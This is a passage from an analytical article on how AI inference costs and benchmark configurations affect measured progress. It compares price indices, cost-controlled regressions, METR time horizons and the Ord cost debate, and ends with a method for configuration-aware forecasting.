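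Zhu built an index of the price per completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on Artificial Analysis' set of tests. The index rose by 0.31 a year in logs in the pooled regression and by 0.79 in a version with seven-month windows. It fell by 0.48 in the 13-month version, but every estimate's interval included zero, and this one ran from a fall of 1.45 to a rise of 0.62.

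The main problem was the token counts, which Artificial Analysis had measured only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu had to apply them to earlier months, as far back as April 2025. Two thirds of the observations date from before July 2026, so the data omit any change in how many tokens a model used while it was on the market. The 13-month version also covers only March to July 2026.

The first version of Zhu's paper reported a per-task result, which the November version withdraws. These data don't show even the direction of the change. Monthly token counts would help, and testers could easily provide them by saving the number of tokens with every score.

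### Following the cheapest model

Instead of using hedonic regression, some price series fix a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks, using prices per token. The lowest price for matching GPT-4's original score of 33% on GPQA-Diamond was $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, $15 in November 2023, $6 in February 2024, $0.50 in March 2024, $0.13 in May 2024 and $0.12 in December 2024. A line fitted to the logarithms of these prices shows them falling by a factor of 40 a year. Using only the first and last prices gives a factor of about 27 a year. Nearly all of the fall took place by May 2024.

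Epoch AI's estimates of how fast prices fall range from 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The slowest rate is for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on the coding test HumanEval, over 18 months. The fastest is for matching GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond, where only four models set record low prices, all within seven months. The price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in that time, a factor of about 60, and the figure of 900 is an extrapolation of that pace to a full year.

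The models that set these record prices generally answered without long reasoning, so the price per token was still a fair guide to the price of an answer. That is not true of later models, so *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) uses the cost of running the benchmark instead. It identifies the cheapest combination of model, effort setting and token budget that reaches a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. Since 2023, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or by a factor of about 13 a year.

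*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, gives an example from GPQA-Diamond. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. This 725-fold drop, equivalent to about 80-fold a year, is far from typical. Costs fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year on games and 16 to 19 a year on mathematics.

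The cost of reaching a score also falls more slowly as time passes after a model first reaches it. It falls by a factor of 75 a year at first, but by only 4.7 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. The settings may also contribute, because the first model to reach a score often does so at a high effort level, which raises the starting price.

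### Why the rates differ

Expressed in the same unit, the series still disagree widely.

| Series | Period | What stays constant | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | January 2025 to July 2026 | The model | 1.07 |
| Zhu, hedonic | January 2025 to July 2026 | Estimated capability | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| OECD | March 2023 to January 2025 | Quality by formula | 2.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | February 2024 to October 2026 | Capability, speed and other features | 3.4 |
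| Roodman | Since 2023 | Score on one benchmark | 13 |
| Epoch AI | November 2021 to February 2025 | Score on one benchmark | 9 to 900 |

The two fastest series follow the cheapest model, while the others average over many models. That difference alone explains less of the gap between them than one might expect. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability, which fell by a factor of 1.6 a year for models above the January 2025 median and 2.3 for those above the 75th percentile. These rates are close to the hedonic range.

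Measuring quality by a fixed score on a single benchmark probably matters more. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo counted as a match for GPT-4 in June 2023 because it scored 71% and GPT-4 had scored 67%, so the price of "GPT-4's performance" fell from $37.50 to $3.25. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo was 18 points behind, and the first cheaper model to match GPT-4 was GPT-4 Turbo, at $15, five months later. To set a new low price on Zhu's scale, a cheap model has to do well on many benchmarks rather than just one.

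When many models and settings are tested against a threshold, the cheapest one that clears it is also more likely than the others to have scored well by luck. Luck worth a few points can't explain a factor of 13, but it biases the estimate in the same direction as using a single benchmark does.

Roodman's series accounts for the number of tokens a model needs to reach a given score, so changes in token use can raise or lower the measured price. The hedonic series in the table do not include this effect. The series also cover different periods, and one that includes many newly reached scores will fall faster than one that follows old ones. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of a given benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, which is between the hedonic rates and Roodman's.

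A forecaster who wants to know when a task will become affordable should use the rate of price decline for similar tasks, measured per task and at a similar time after a model first managed them. None of these rates measures how fast the weights are improving, because the price of a fixed score can also fall through shorter reasoning, cheaper chips or lower profit margins. A company can also lower that price without any technical progress by selling below cost.

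## Progress at constant cost

Besides tracking the cost of reaching a given score, as in the last section, a forecaster can track how scores change at a constant cost. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues do both with the same data. On one of their three benchmarks, about half of the yearly gain in scores disappears when they hold cost constant, while on the other two most of it remains.

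The cost of a benchmark run is the number of tokens the model used in Epoch AI's tests multiplied by the price per token. The prices come from old versions of Artificial Analysis' website and cover April 2024 to November 2025. Each is the lowest price that any provider charged. A price change counts as a new data point, so the 138 points for GPQA-Diamond come from 93 models. OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a high-school mathematics contest (AIME in the tables below), has 109 points, and SWE-bench Verified has only 21.

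Their main results use only the models on the Pareto frontier, those that no earlier model beat on both score and cost, because a buyer who wants value for money would choose among these. The first regression is

log(cost) = a + s × logit(score) + c × date + noise

where c is the yearly change in log cost at a constant score. The table converts it into the number of times cheaper a score becomes each year, with 90% intervals.

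| Benchmark | Pareto frontier | All models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) |
| AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0 (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | 1.6 (0.4 to 6.9) |

The headline estimate that costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year therefore comes mainly from GPQA-Diamond and AIME. The SWE-bench Verified data are compatible with no fall. The rate also varies with model score. Costs fell by a factor of 31 a year for the group of models with the highest GPQA-Diamond scores, but by a factor of only 1.7 for the group with the lowest.

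Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall is technical. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of running it. Among open-weight models on the Pareto frontier, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7 on AIME. They attribute a factor of about 1.4 to cheaper hardware and the remaining factor of roughly 3 to better algorithms, which they define broadly enough to include better training data. This estimate is fragile, because the GPQA-Diamond figure is only 1.2, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.4, across all open-weight models, not just those on the frontier.

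Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. This cost can rise even as prices fall if each new record takes far more computation than the last. In the paper's illustration, prices fall tenfold while the next small improvement needs 100 times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

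### How much of the trend is cost

The second regression puts the score on the left:

logit(score) = a + m × date + g × log(cost) + noise

Gundlach and colleagues fitted it with and without the cost term. The table gives the results for the Pareto frontier, with standard errors.

| Benchmark | Data points | Logits a year, cost ignored | Logits a year, cost constant | Cost coefficient g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
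| GPQA-Diamond | 53 | 1.30 ± 0.22 | 0.68 ± 0.06 | 0.57 |
| AIME | 42 | 2.6 ± 0.63 | 2.2 ± 0.21 | 1.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 1.10 ± 0.57 | 0.89 ± 0.33 | 0.73 |

For a model that starts at 50% on GPQA-Diamond, the two trends lead to 79% and 66% a year later.

The earlier rule for a bent trend, b = m + g × d, provides a check on these numbers. The trend on GPQA-Diamond drops by 0.62, so log cost must have drifted upward by 0.62/0.57 = 1.09 a year. Costs would then have tripled each year if the logarithms are natural, or risen twelvefold each year if they are base 10.

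The paper writes "log" without giving a base, but only base 10 fits its tables. Both regressions use the same 53 points, so the slope of score on cost, multiplied by the slope of cost on score, has to equal the share of the remaining variation in scores that cost explains. That share can't exceed 1. Applying the same rule to the first regression gives the slope of cost on score:

s = (1.09 + log₁₀ 5.3) / 1.30 = 1.40

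The product is 1.40 × 0.57 = 0.80. The regressions' R² values give the same share, since adding cost raises R² from 0.41 to 0.88, which is 80% of the variation that date left unexplained. With natural logarithms, the product would be 1.21, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1. The other two benchmarks lead to the same conclusion.

On GPQA-Diamond, a tenfold increase in cost is associated with a gain of 0.57 logits, or 0.17 per doubling, and costs in this sample rose about twelvefold a year. On AIME, a tenfold increase is associated with a much larger gain of 1.5 logits. Holding cost constant still barely lowers the AIME trend, because costs in that sample only about doubled each year, as they did for SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved performance in mathematics and coding without directly raising inference costs, which would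 fit this pattern.

The second regression gives another estimate of how fast a fixed score gets cheaper. If scores rise by 0.68 logits a year at constant cost, and a tenfold increase in cost adds 0.57, a buyer can cut spending by a factor of 10^(0.68/0.57), or about 16, each year and keep the same expected score. The first regression gave 5.3 for the same 53 points. The estimates differ because the first regression treats the scatter around the line as variation in cost, and the second treats it as variation in scores. If the scatter includes both, the true factor is between the two estimates. The same calculation for AIME gives 29, against 12 from the first regression. The estimate depends about as much on which variable is regressed on the other as on which benchmark is used.

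The contrast between benchmarks also appears with a simpler method. Gundlach and colleagues set a series of cost limits and plotted the best score below each limit over time. On GPQA-Diamond, progress under the lower limits levelled off while the best score without a limit kept rising. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, progress was about as fast under low limits as under high ones. A 10-cent AIME run scored about as well as a one-dollar run had roughly three months earlier.

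### What a cost control removes

The drop on GPQA-Diamond doesn't appear among the seven models that held the record, whose trend is 1.00 logits a year whether or not the regression includes cost. Adding cost raises the standard error of the trend only from 0.076 to 0.10, so the regression can still separate cost from date in this sample. But each record-holder is in the sample because it beat the one before, so scores rise with date whatever the models cost, and seven such points are weak evidence either way. On AIME, which has five record-holders, controlling for cost raises the trend from 2.5 to 3.3 logits a year.

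The paper's summary figure changes both the sample and the cost control. It compares the trend for record-holders without a cost control (1.00) with the trend for the Pareto frontier at constant cost (0.68), and the first is 48% steeper. Within the Pareto frontier, controlling for cost lowers the trend from 1.30 to 0.68, which happens to be a 48% drop too. For AIME and SWE-bench Verified, comparing across the two samples gives gaps of 14% and 12%, while controlling for cost within the Pareto frontier lowers the trends by 15% and 19%.

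The data also contain fewer independent observations than points, because a model with three prices contributes three points with the same score. The published standard errors are therefore probably too small. Before controlling for cost, even the published standard error for the SWE-bench Verified trend is half as large as the trend.

A bigger problem for anyone who wants to isolate the weights is that cost is the price per token times the number of tokens, so it doesn't measure inference configuration alone. Large models cost more per token than small ones, so holding cost constant removes some of the gain from training larger models, even though that gain is in the weights. It also counts a provider's profit margin as computation.

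On the other hand, the trend at constant cost includes improvements that don't come from the weights. If chips get 30% cheaper each year, the same money buys 1.4 times as much computation. At 0.57 logits per tenfold increase in computation, this accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.68 logits a year, provided companies pass the saving on. Price cuts driven by competition add a little more. The figure of 0.68 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much more a buyer gets for the same money, but it could be above or below the rate at which the weights are improving.

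Training can also raise scores by increasing inference cost. If a developer trains a model to use ten times as many tokens, and it gains 0.57 logits, the regression attributes the whole gain to cost. The same interaction made it hard to separate the effects of training and inference in reasoning models earlier. Statisticians call cost a mediator in this case, and controlling for it hides part of training's effect. A forecaster who wants to know what training achieved should therefore report the trends both with and without cost held constant, while the constant-cost trend suits a buyer with a fixed budget.

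### Running until the curve flattens

GPQA-Diamond has the same 198 questions every year, so when a model costs more to run on it, the extra money goes toward the same work. METR's time horizons are harder to interpret because the tasks get longer as the models improve.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 tasks, which took people from about a second to 30 hours. They found that the time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months, and possibly faster from 2024. METR (2026) notes in a July review of ways to measure ability that the tests used token limits high enough for the success rate to level off.

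The procedure is now fairly standard. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers first choose a scaffold for each model on a small set of practice tasks. They then make six runs at each real task, about 1,000 runs in all, and check afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. METR does this by plotting the time horizon at every token count up to the limit, counting runs unfinished at that point as failures. The resulting curve resembles the success curves in the AISI study. If it is flat at the end, a larger token budget would probably not have helped.

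The token limits have varied. In February, METR (2026) reported a budget of 8 million tokens per attempt for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reported a budget of 32 million, its highest at the time, partly because the API made the scaffold use more tokens per step. That model gained only modestly beyond 5 million tokens. When Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code, its performance had not clearly leveled off at 8 million tokens. METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

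The choice of scaffold also mattered little in the February tests. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's own simple scaffold in 50.7% of the samples for Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5% of the samples for GPT-5.

In the rule for a bent trend, a flat curve means that g is close to zero at the limit, so raising the limit from one model to the next adds almost nothing to the slope, even if the limit quadruples. Measuring where the curve is flat is a sensible way to find out what a model can do when cost doesn't matter, and it prevents budget drift from distorting the time-horizon trend the way it distorts other benchmarks.

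But it works only where the curves flatten. In the AISI hacking tests, models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Some of METR's curves also turn upward at the end, because some models don't submit an answer until they get a reminder that they are running out of tokens. METR published the GPT-5 chart partly to show that it might have stopped that model too early. In July, METR (2026) acknowledged that the time horizon doesn't fully specify a budget for the agent. It considers this a small problem as long as performance levels off well below the cost of human labour, and an important one if an agent is still improving when it has cost about as much as a person would.

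A flat curve also doesn't show how much it cost to reach the plateau. One model might reach its limit at $1 and another at $500.

### Ord's hourly costs

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) uses the chart in METR's GPT-5 report that shows the time horizon several models reach at each level of spending per task. Ord had first asked METR for its spending on each model, but METR explained that those figures would not answer his question because it runs models past the point where they stop improving, sometimes just past it and sometimes many times further.

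His measure is an hourly cost, meaning the cost of a task at the model's time horizon divided by the length of that horizon in human working hours. If a model spends c dollars to reach a horizon of h hours, the hourly cost is r = c/h, so

log h = log c − log r

On a chart with logarithmic axes, all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. A lower hourly cost gives a parallel line further to the left. Human workers follow such a line closely, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. Ord put the human rate at about $120 an hour. The models' curves start steeper than this line and then flatten.

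Ord marked two points on each curve. At the sweet spot, the curve just touches a line of constant hourly cost. The model's hourly cost is lowest here, and each dollar spent beyond this point adds less horizon than the average dollar before it. At the saturation point, the slope has fallen to a tenth, so a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord notes that the one-tenth threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

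The models' lowest rates ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for o3. Near the end of their curves, the models were far more expensive. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its plateau began. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 an hour at two hours, so a horizon 2.7 times as long cost about 24 times as much per task. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the human rate, for tasks it fails half the time.

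Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that the time-horizon trend depends partly on unsustainable growth in spending. If so, there would be a growing delay between when a model first reaches a one-week horizon and when using it for week-long work makes economic sense.

Ord acknowledged that the chart covers only a few models, that the upward turns at the end make the saturation points uncertain, and that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer reasoning models from those of o1, an expensive predecessor. The true costs of o3 and GPT-5 could be several times lower, and these two models raise the correlation most. Ord also did not calculate a trend line, and he compared hourly cost with time horizon rather than release date, so the chart supports "better models cost more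 per hour" more directly than "the hourly cost is rising over time".

### The case that costs have kept pace

The LessWrong post mentioned earlier, which put AI costs at roughly 3% of human costs, was a 2026 reply to Ord. It used METR's published records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, the post took solved tasks close in length to the model's time horizon and divided the cost of each run by the cost of a person doing the same task. The median ratio did not rise as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

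The reply's main objection to Ord concerns the budget he divides by the horizon. METR fits its curve to all of the tasks, including successes on tasks much longer than the horizon, and a spending limit turns the expensive successes into failures. For example, a hypothetical model that always spends $2 per hour of human work has a horizon of 1.6 hours but also solves some four-hour tasks for $8 each. A limit below $8 would turn those successes into failures and shorten the fitted horizon. The budget needed for the full horizon is therefore $8, and Ord's method gives $8/1.6 = $5 an hour, although the model never spent more than $2 an hour.

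GPT-5, for example, solved tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, while Ord's method requires a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Across the models in the reply, the method overstated the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64. If the tasks that matter take about four hours and the horizon is 1.6 hours, the difference in length explains only a factor of about 2.5. The rest is presumably because the limit has to cover the most expensive successful runs, while the reply's figure describes a typical one.

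This objection seems right about the level of costs, since a buyer who sets a $10 limit pays $1.29 when the run costs $1.29. It also weakens Ord's evidence on the trend. If the overstatement varies sevenfold between models, it can easily create or hide a correlation among a handful of them.

The 3% figure has its own weakness, because it covers only successful runs. At the time horizon, about half the runs fail, so a user pays on average for one failure with every success. If failures cost as much as successes, the real figure is 6%. If they cost ten times as much, because the model keeps running until its budget runs out, it is 33%. Including failures made a clear difference for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are expensive, and little difference for most other models.

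Successful runs may also be unusually cheap. If a model can solve only the easiest of the eight-hour tasks, the cost of those runs is weak evidence of what the harder ones would cost. The reply partly addresses this by using the 80% horizon, where most runs succeed. The cost there was still well below that of human labour.

### Time horizons with a spending limit

The same reply contains a second test that deals with failures better. It defines an affordable time horizon as the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing for less than a set fraction of the human cost. For a task that takes a person time t,

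p(success within the limit) = p(success) × p(cost within the limit, given success)

Each factor gets its own logistic curve because longer tasks are harder to solve, but successful runs on them are more likely to fall within the limit.

With no cost limit, the time horizon doubled about every three months among models released since 2024. With cost limited to a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human cost, the horizon still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months. Tighter limits shorten the horizon at any given date but barely change its growth rate. Controlling for relative cost therefore removes very little of the trend in time horizons, whereas controlling for absolute cost removed half of the trend on GPQA-Diamond.

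A limit also bounds the cost of failure. If the user stops every run at a thirty-second of the human cost, and half of the runs succeed, the average spending per success is at most

(1/32) / 0.5 = 1/16

or about 6% of the human cost. This holds however much the failed runs would have gone on to spend. It leaves out the cost of finding out which runs succeeded, which is small when there is a test suite and can be most of the expense when a person has to check the work.

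The test is weaker than its four nearly identical doubling times suggest. The limits were applied after the runs, and a model told its limit in advance might have used fewer tokens. The strictest limits also excluded some models, so each doubling time is based on a slightly different set. The costs are also estimates. METR's records mostly give only a total token count for each run, so the analysis multiplies that count by the average of the input and output prices. Agents usually read far more tokens than they write, so the estimate could be well off for individual runs.

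Both sides also rely on comparing absolute token use between models, which METR warns is misleading in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because interfaces and scaffolds differ. These differences would have to change steadily over time, and by a large factor, to make a rising cost ratio look flat, but nobody has ruled this out by running all the models in one scaffold.

On balance, the reply has better evidence than Ord for METR's software tasks, because it uses more models, newer models, and the costs of particular runs. Inference spending may still have contributed to AI progress, since costs per task have risen a lot and a buyer with a fixed sum for each task would have seen slower progress.

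This also helps reconcile the reply with *The Price of Progress*. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, and one that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold. The cost per task can rise just as fast without becoming a larger fraction of the human cost. The questions in GPQA-Diamond stay the same length, so a twelvefold yearly rise in cost there is also a rise relative to the human cost. But the cost started very low, with a median on the Pareto frontier of 8 cents for all 198 questions, so it can grow for some years before it approaches an expert's fee.

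### How long a high price lasts

Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026 that even if a new capability starts out too expensive, its price may soon fall. It pointed out that every model in his comparison was among the best available when it was released. The comparison therefore shows what a new capability costs at release, but not how its price changes afterwards.

Its main example is the FrontierMath result described earlier, in which GPT-5.2 at low effort matched the score o4-mini had reached at high effort eight months earlier, for about a third of the cost. Token use fell by a factor of 8.6, but cost fell less because each of GPT-5.2's tokens was nearly three times as expensive. A threefold fall in cost over eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold fall per year, at the lower end of Epoch AI's rough overall estimate of five- to tenfold.

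Epoch AI gives several reasons for expecting such falls. Developers can train a small model on a large model's reasoning, which makes each token cheaper. They can also train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Better inference software and newer chips lower the cost further. At the fastest rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

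This trend could slow. Below some size, a model may lack the general ability to work as an agent, however well its developer trains it. Small models trained on the output of larger ones do particularly well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle elsewhere, so the cost of real work may fall more slowly than the cost of a given benchmark score.

Epoch AI's argument implies a limit on how long a high price lasts, which is compatible with Ord's claim that first-day prices are rising. If costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a capability that starts at ten times what buyers will pay becomes affordable after 12 to 17 months. If the next capability starts at 100 times what they will pay, the wait doubles. Ord predicted that this wait would keep growing, which requires first-day costs to keep rising relative to the value of the work. Data from METR's tasks show no sign of such a rise so far.

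### Data that would settle the dispute

The expenditure horizon compares agents and humans at equal cost. METR defined it in July 2026 as the budget at which an agent and a human make equal progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

The first test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. By then, human contributors had cut the program's training time to less than 90 seconds. Two regular contributors estimated that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then let agents work on the same program in six long runs, which cost more than $10,000 in total.

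GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had expenditure horizons of zero because their reported improvements disappeared when METR timed their final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress, and the highest estimate of their horizons was about $3,000. On this problem, the budget up to which an agent competes with a person has grown between model generations, whereas a rising relative cost would have shrunk it. Yet additional spending still stopped producing gains for the agents long before it did for the humans, much as in Ord's curves. The evidence comes from one problem and a very uncertain estimate of human cost.

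In most of the test's runs, 70% to 90% of the cost came from the agents' experiments on rented chips, which a token count would not include. METR thinks its scaffold was wasteful here because it kept the chips available all the time. Comparisons of hourly costs on research tasks would need to include this spending.

For METR's main task suite, the dispute comes down to a quantity that nobody has published. The review of measures by METR describes it under the name "cost-of-pass", a measure by Erol and colleagues:

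cost per success = average cost of an attempt / probability of success

This cost includes failed attempts, as long as attempts are independent. Dividing it by the human cost of the same task, at each model's time horizon, gives a ratio for each model that can be plotted against release date. A rising line would support Ord, and a flat or falling one would support the reply.

To calculate progress at constant cost properly, METR would have to publish the cost of every run, successful or not, with separate counts of input, output and cached tokens and the prices at the time. The models would need to run in the same scaffold, or at least in two scaffolds with several models run in both. Some runs should have an enforced spending limit that is stated to the model in advance, because a model told it has 32 million tokens may plan differently from one told it has 2 million. The test should also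 include older models, while their developers still offer them, because the argument is about a trend.

Long tasks are the hardest part to obtain. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Timing people on work that long is expensive, and the relative cost of an agent matters most at those lengths for the newest models.

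## Forecasts that control for configuration

Forecasters who want a single trend line for AI often use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which pools 59 benchmarks and gives each of 264 models one number. Many of these models have several scores on the same benchmark, from different effort levels or providers. Epoch AI uses the highest score to capture the upper end of what a model can do. It combines results only for models with the same name and release date.

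This rule removes some of the faults described earlier. A model that did badly through one unreliable provider keeps its better score from another, and a tester who sets a model's effort too low can't lower its score. The result suits a forecaster who wants to know what the best system can do at any price.

The rule hides the price, though, and it can also combine results from settings that nobody could use together. Suppose a model scores 60% in coding and 40% in mathematics at medium effort, and 50% and 70% at maximum effort. The index counts 60% and 70%, although neither setting produces both scores. Newer models also tend to offer more effort levels, which gives them more chances to get a high score, including by luck. Earlier versions of the index's data listed effort settings as separate entries, such as GPT-5 mini (medium), so a forecaster who joins old data to new may see a jump caused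 by the change in recording rather than by any model.

Epoch AI reports that since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning models write far more tokens per answer, so some of that difference comes from the interaction between training and token budget, which is hard to attribute to either one alone.

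### What the Bayesian revision changed

The index has the same form as Zhu's capability scale and gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and slope α. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A new scaffold that adds 0.5 logits therefore looks like 6 points of extra capability on WeirdML and 2.4 on ARC-AGI.

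In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it estimates these quantities. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* gives the aims as better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The new method estimates a range of plausible values for every C, D and α together. Each model's published score is the average of its range, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. Each benchmark now also has its own noise level, which varies with the expected score. For example, noise of 10 points at an expected score of 50% shrinks to 6 points at 90%.

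The revised method assumes nothing about release dates or computation, so it doesn't impose a shape on the trend. It also has no term for effort, budget or scaffold. If a better scaffold raised every 2026 model by 0.4 logits on every benchmark, the gain would appear as higher estimated capability, and the intervals would be no wider. The intervals cover noise around a model's typical performance, but a steady drift in configuration shifts the typical performance itself.

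Even the size of an ECI point depends partly on inference configuration. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, each at its best settings. If part of GPT-5's lead comes from longer reasoning, that effect is included in the size of every point.

Saturated benchmarks cause a separate problem. A score of 100% has an infinite logit, so the method lowers it to 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. A score of 99.9% has a logit of 6.9, while 99% has a logit of only 4.6.

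### Building the forecast

A forecaster who wants to control for configuration should start by specifying it in the question. "When will a model score 90% on this benchmark?" is ambiguous about cost. "When will any system score 90%, whatever it costs?" and "When will a model score 90% for a dollar a run?" are both clear, and they require different assumptions about budgets.

The next step is to collect the configuration behind every score: the tokens allowed and used (counting input, output and cached tokens separately), the cost at that day's prices, the effort level, the scaffold and its version, the provider and interface, the submission rules, and the number of runs. Testers should also save the transcripts. If they know how many tokens each attempt had used when it succeeded, they can work out the score at any smaller budget without running the model again.

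Next, whenever the configuration changes, testers run some older models in the new configuration and some newer models in the old one. These linking runs fill the mixed cells of the four-score table. Using several models is better than using one, because a single model may suit one of the scaffolds unusually well. For a model scoring near 50% on a 500-task benchmark, one run in each configuration measures the change in score with a standard error of a little under 0.1 logits, based on the rerun noise that Bjarnason and colleagues found.

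Small errors build up if a forecaster chains links year after year. Four links with independent errors of 0.1 logits each have a combined error of 0.1 × √4 = 0.2 logits. Running the newest models in the first configuration avoids this build-up, provided that the old scaffold still works and doesn't limit the new models' performance.

With these data, the forecaster can fit a version of the regression described alongside the price indices:

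logit(score) = model constant + g × log₁₀(budget) + scaffold effect + noise

The slope of the model constants against release date is m, the models' yearly progress at a fixed configuration. If g differs between generations, the forecaster also has to say which budget m refers to.

The forecast then has separate parts for the models and the configuration:

logit(score in t years) = logit(score today) + m × t + g × d × t + s

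Here d is the expected yearly growth in the logarithm of the budget, and s is the total of any one-off changes, such as a repaired scaffold. The past trend is good evidence about m. Evidence about d comes from other sources, such as chip supply, prices and testers' stated plans.

To recombine the parts, the forecaster draws values of m, g, d and s at random from their plausible ranges, calculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The values of m and g must be drawn as a pair from the same fit, because a regression that overestimates the effect of budgets usually underestimates model progress. Treating the two errors as independent would give the wrong range of scores.

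### When the old model is gone

When developers withdraw an old model, nobody can run it in a new configuration. If testers kept the old scaffold, they can still run the new model in it, so only one of the four cells is missing. They can measure the model's gain in the old configuration and the configuration's gain for the new model, which add up to the whole rise, but they can't measure the interaction between model and configuration.

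The simplest estimate of the missing score assumes no interaction between model and configuration, which is risky. In Bulut's figures for model-scaffold pairs, the typical interaction in a four-cell table is 0.6 to 1.1 logits, as much as a year of progress on some benchmarks. It is better to use an open-weight model of about the same age and ability as a stand-in, since anyone who has saved its weights can run it again. Using several stand-ins also shows how much the configuration's effect varies between models.

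A capability scale is the fallback when nothing else connects the old scores to the new ones. The ECI can compare models that share no benchmarks, as long as other models link them. But the scores it uses depend on the configurations testers chose, so the scale can estimate a withdrawn model's capability but can't separate it from the effect of the model's settings.

Testers can avoid most of this by choosing two or three open-weight models now, saving the weights and the inference software, and running the models in every new configuration. The results show how the test conditions have changed, but not how much a leading closed model would have gained from the same change, because newer and stronger models often respond differently.

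### From 50% to 90%

The two slopes that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for GPQA-Diamond show how much these choices can matter. This is only an illustration, because leading models already score above 90% on the test.

Raising a score from 50% to 90% means going from a logit of 0 to 2.20. At 1.30 logits a year, the slope without controlling for cost, this takes 2.20/1.30 = 1.7 years. If the cost of a run is held constant, the slope falls to 0.68 logits a year and the same increase takes 3.2 years.

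In the middle case, spending keeps growing at half its old pace. The cost of a run rose about twelvefold a year in these data, which is 1.09 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Half of that is 0.545, or a factor of 3.5 a year. With 0.57 logits for each tenfold increase in cost, the score rises by

0.68 + 0.57 × 0.545 = 0.99 logits a year

and reaches 90% after 2.2 years. The last column of the table starts from 8 cents, the median cost of a complete run in the sample.

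| Growth in cost per run | Logits a year | Score after one year | Years to 90% | Cost of a run by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelvefold a year | 1.30 | 79% | 1.7 | $5.60 |
| 3.5-fold a year | 0.99 | 73% | 2.2 | $1.30 |
| None | 0.68 | 66% | 3.2 | $0.08 |

The ranges within two standard errors are 1.3 to 2.6 years for the first row and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the last. The true ranges are probably wider, because the published standard errors count the same model several times when its price changes.

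The first row is the ordinary trend line. If configuration keeps growing as it did before, splitting the trend into two parts and adding them back together gives the same forecast, even if the split is wrong. For example, if the effect of a tenfold increase in cost were 0.47 logits instead of 0.57, the models' share would be 0.79 logits a year instead of 0.68, but the total would still be 1.30. The split affects the forecast only when the forecaster expects spending to grow faster or slower than before.

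That use requires causal slopes, and these aren't causal. Cost also reflects a model's size, its provider's margin and its training in long reasoning, so freezing the budget would not remove everything that the regression attributes to cost. The sample is also limited to models on the Pareto frontier, which are there because they scored well for their cost.

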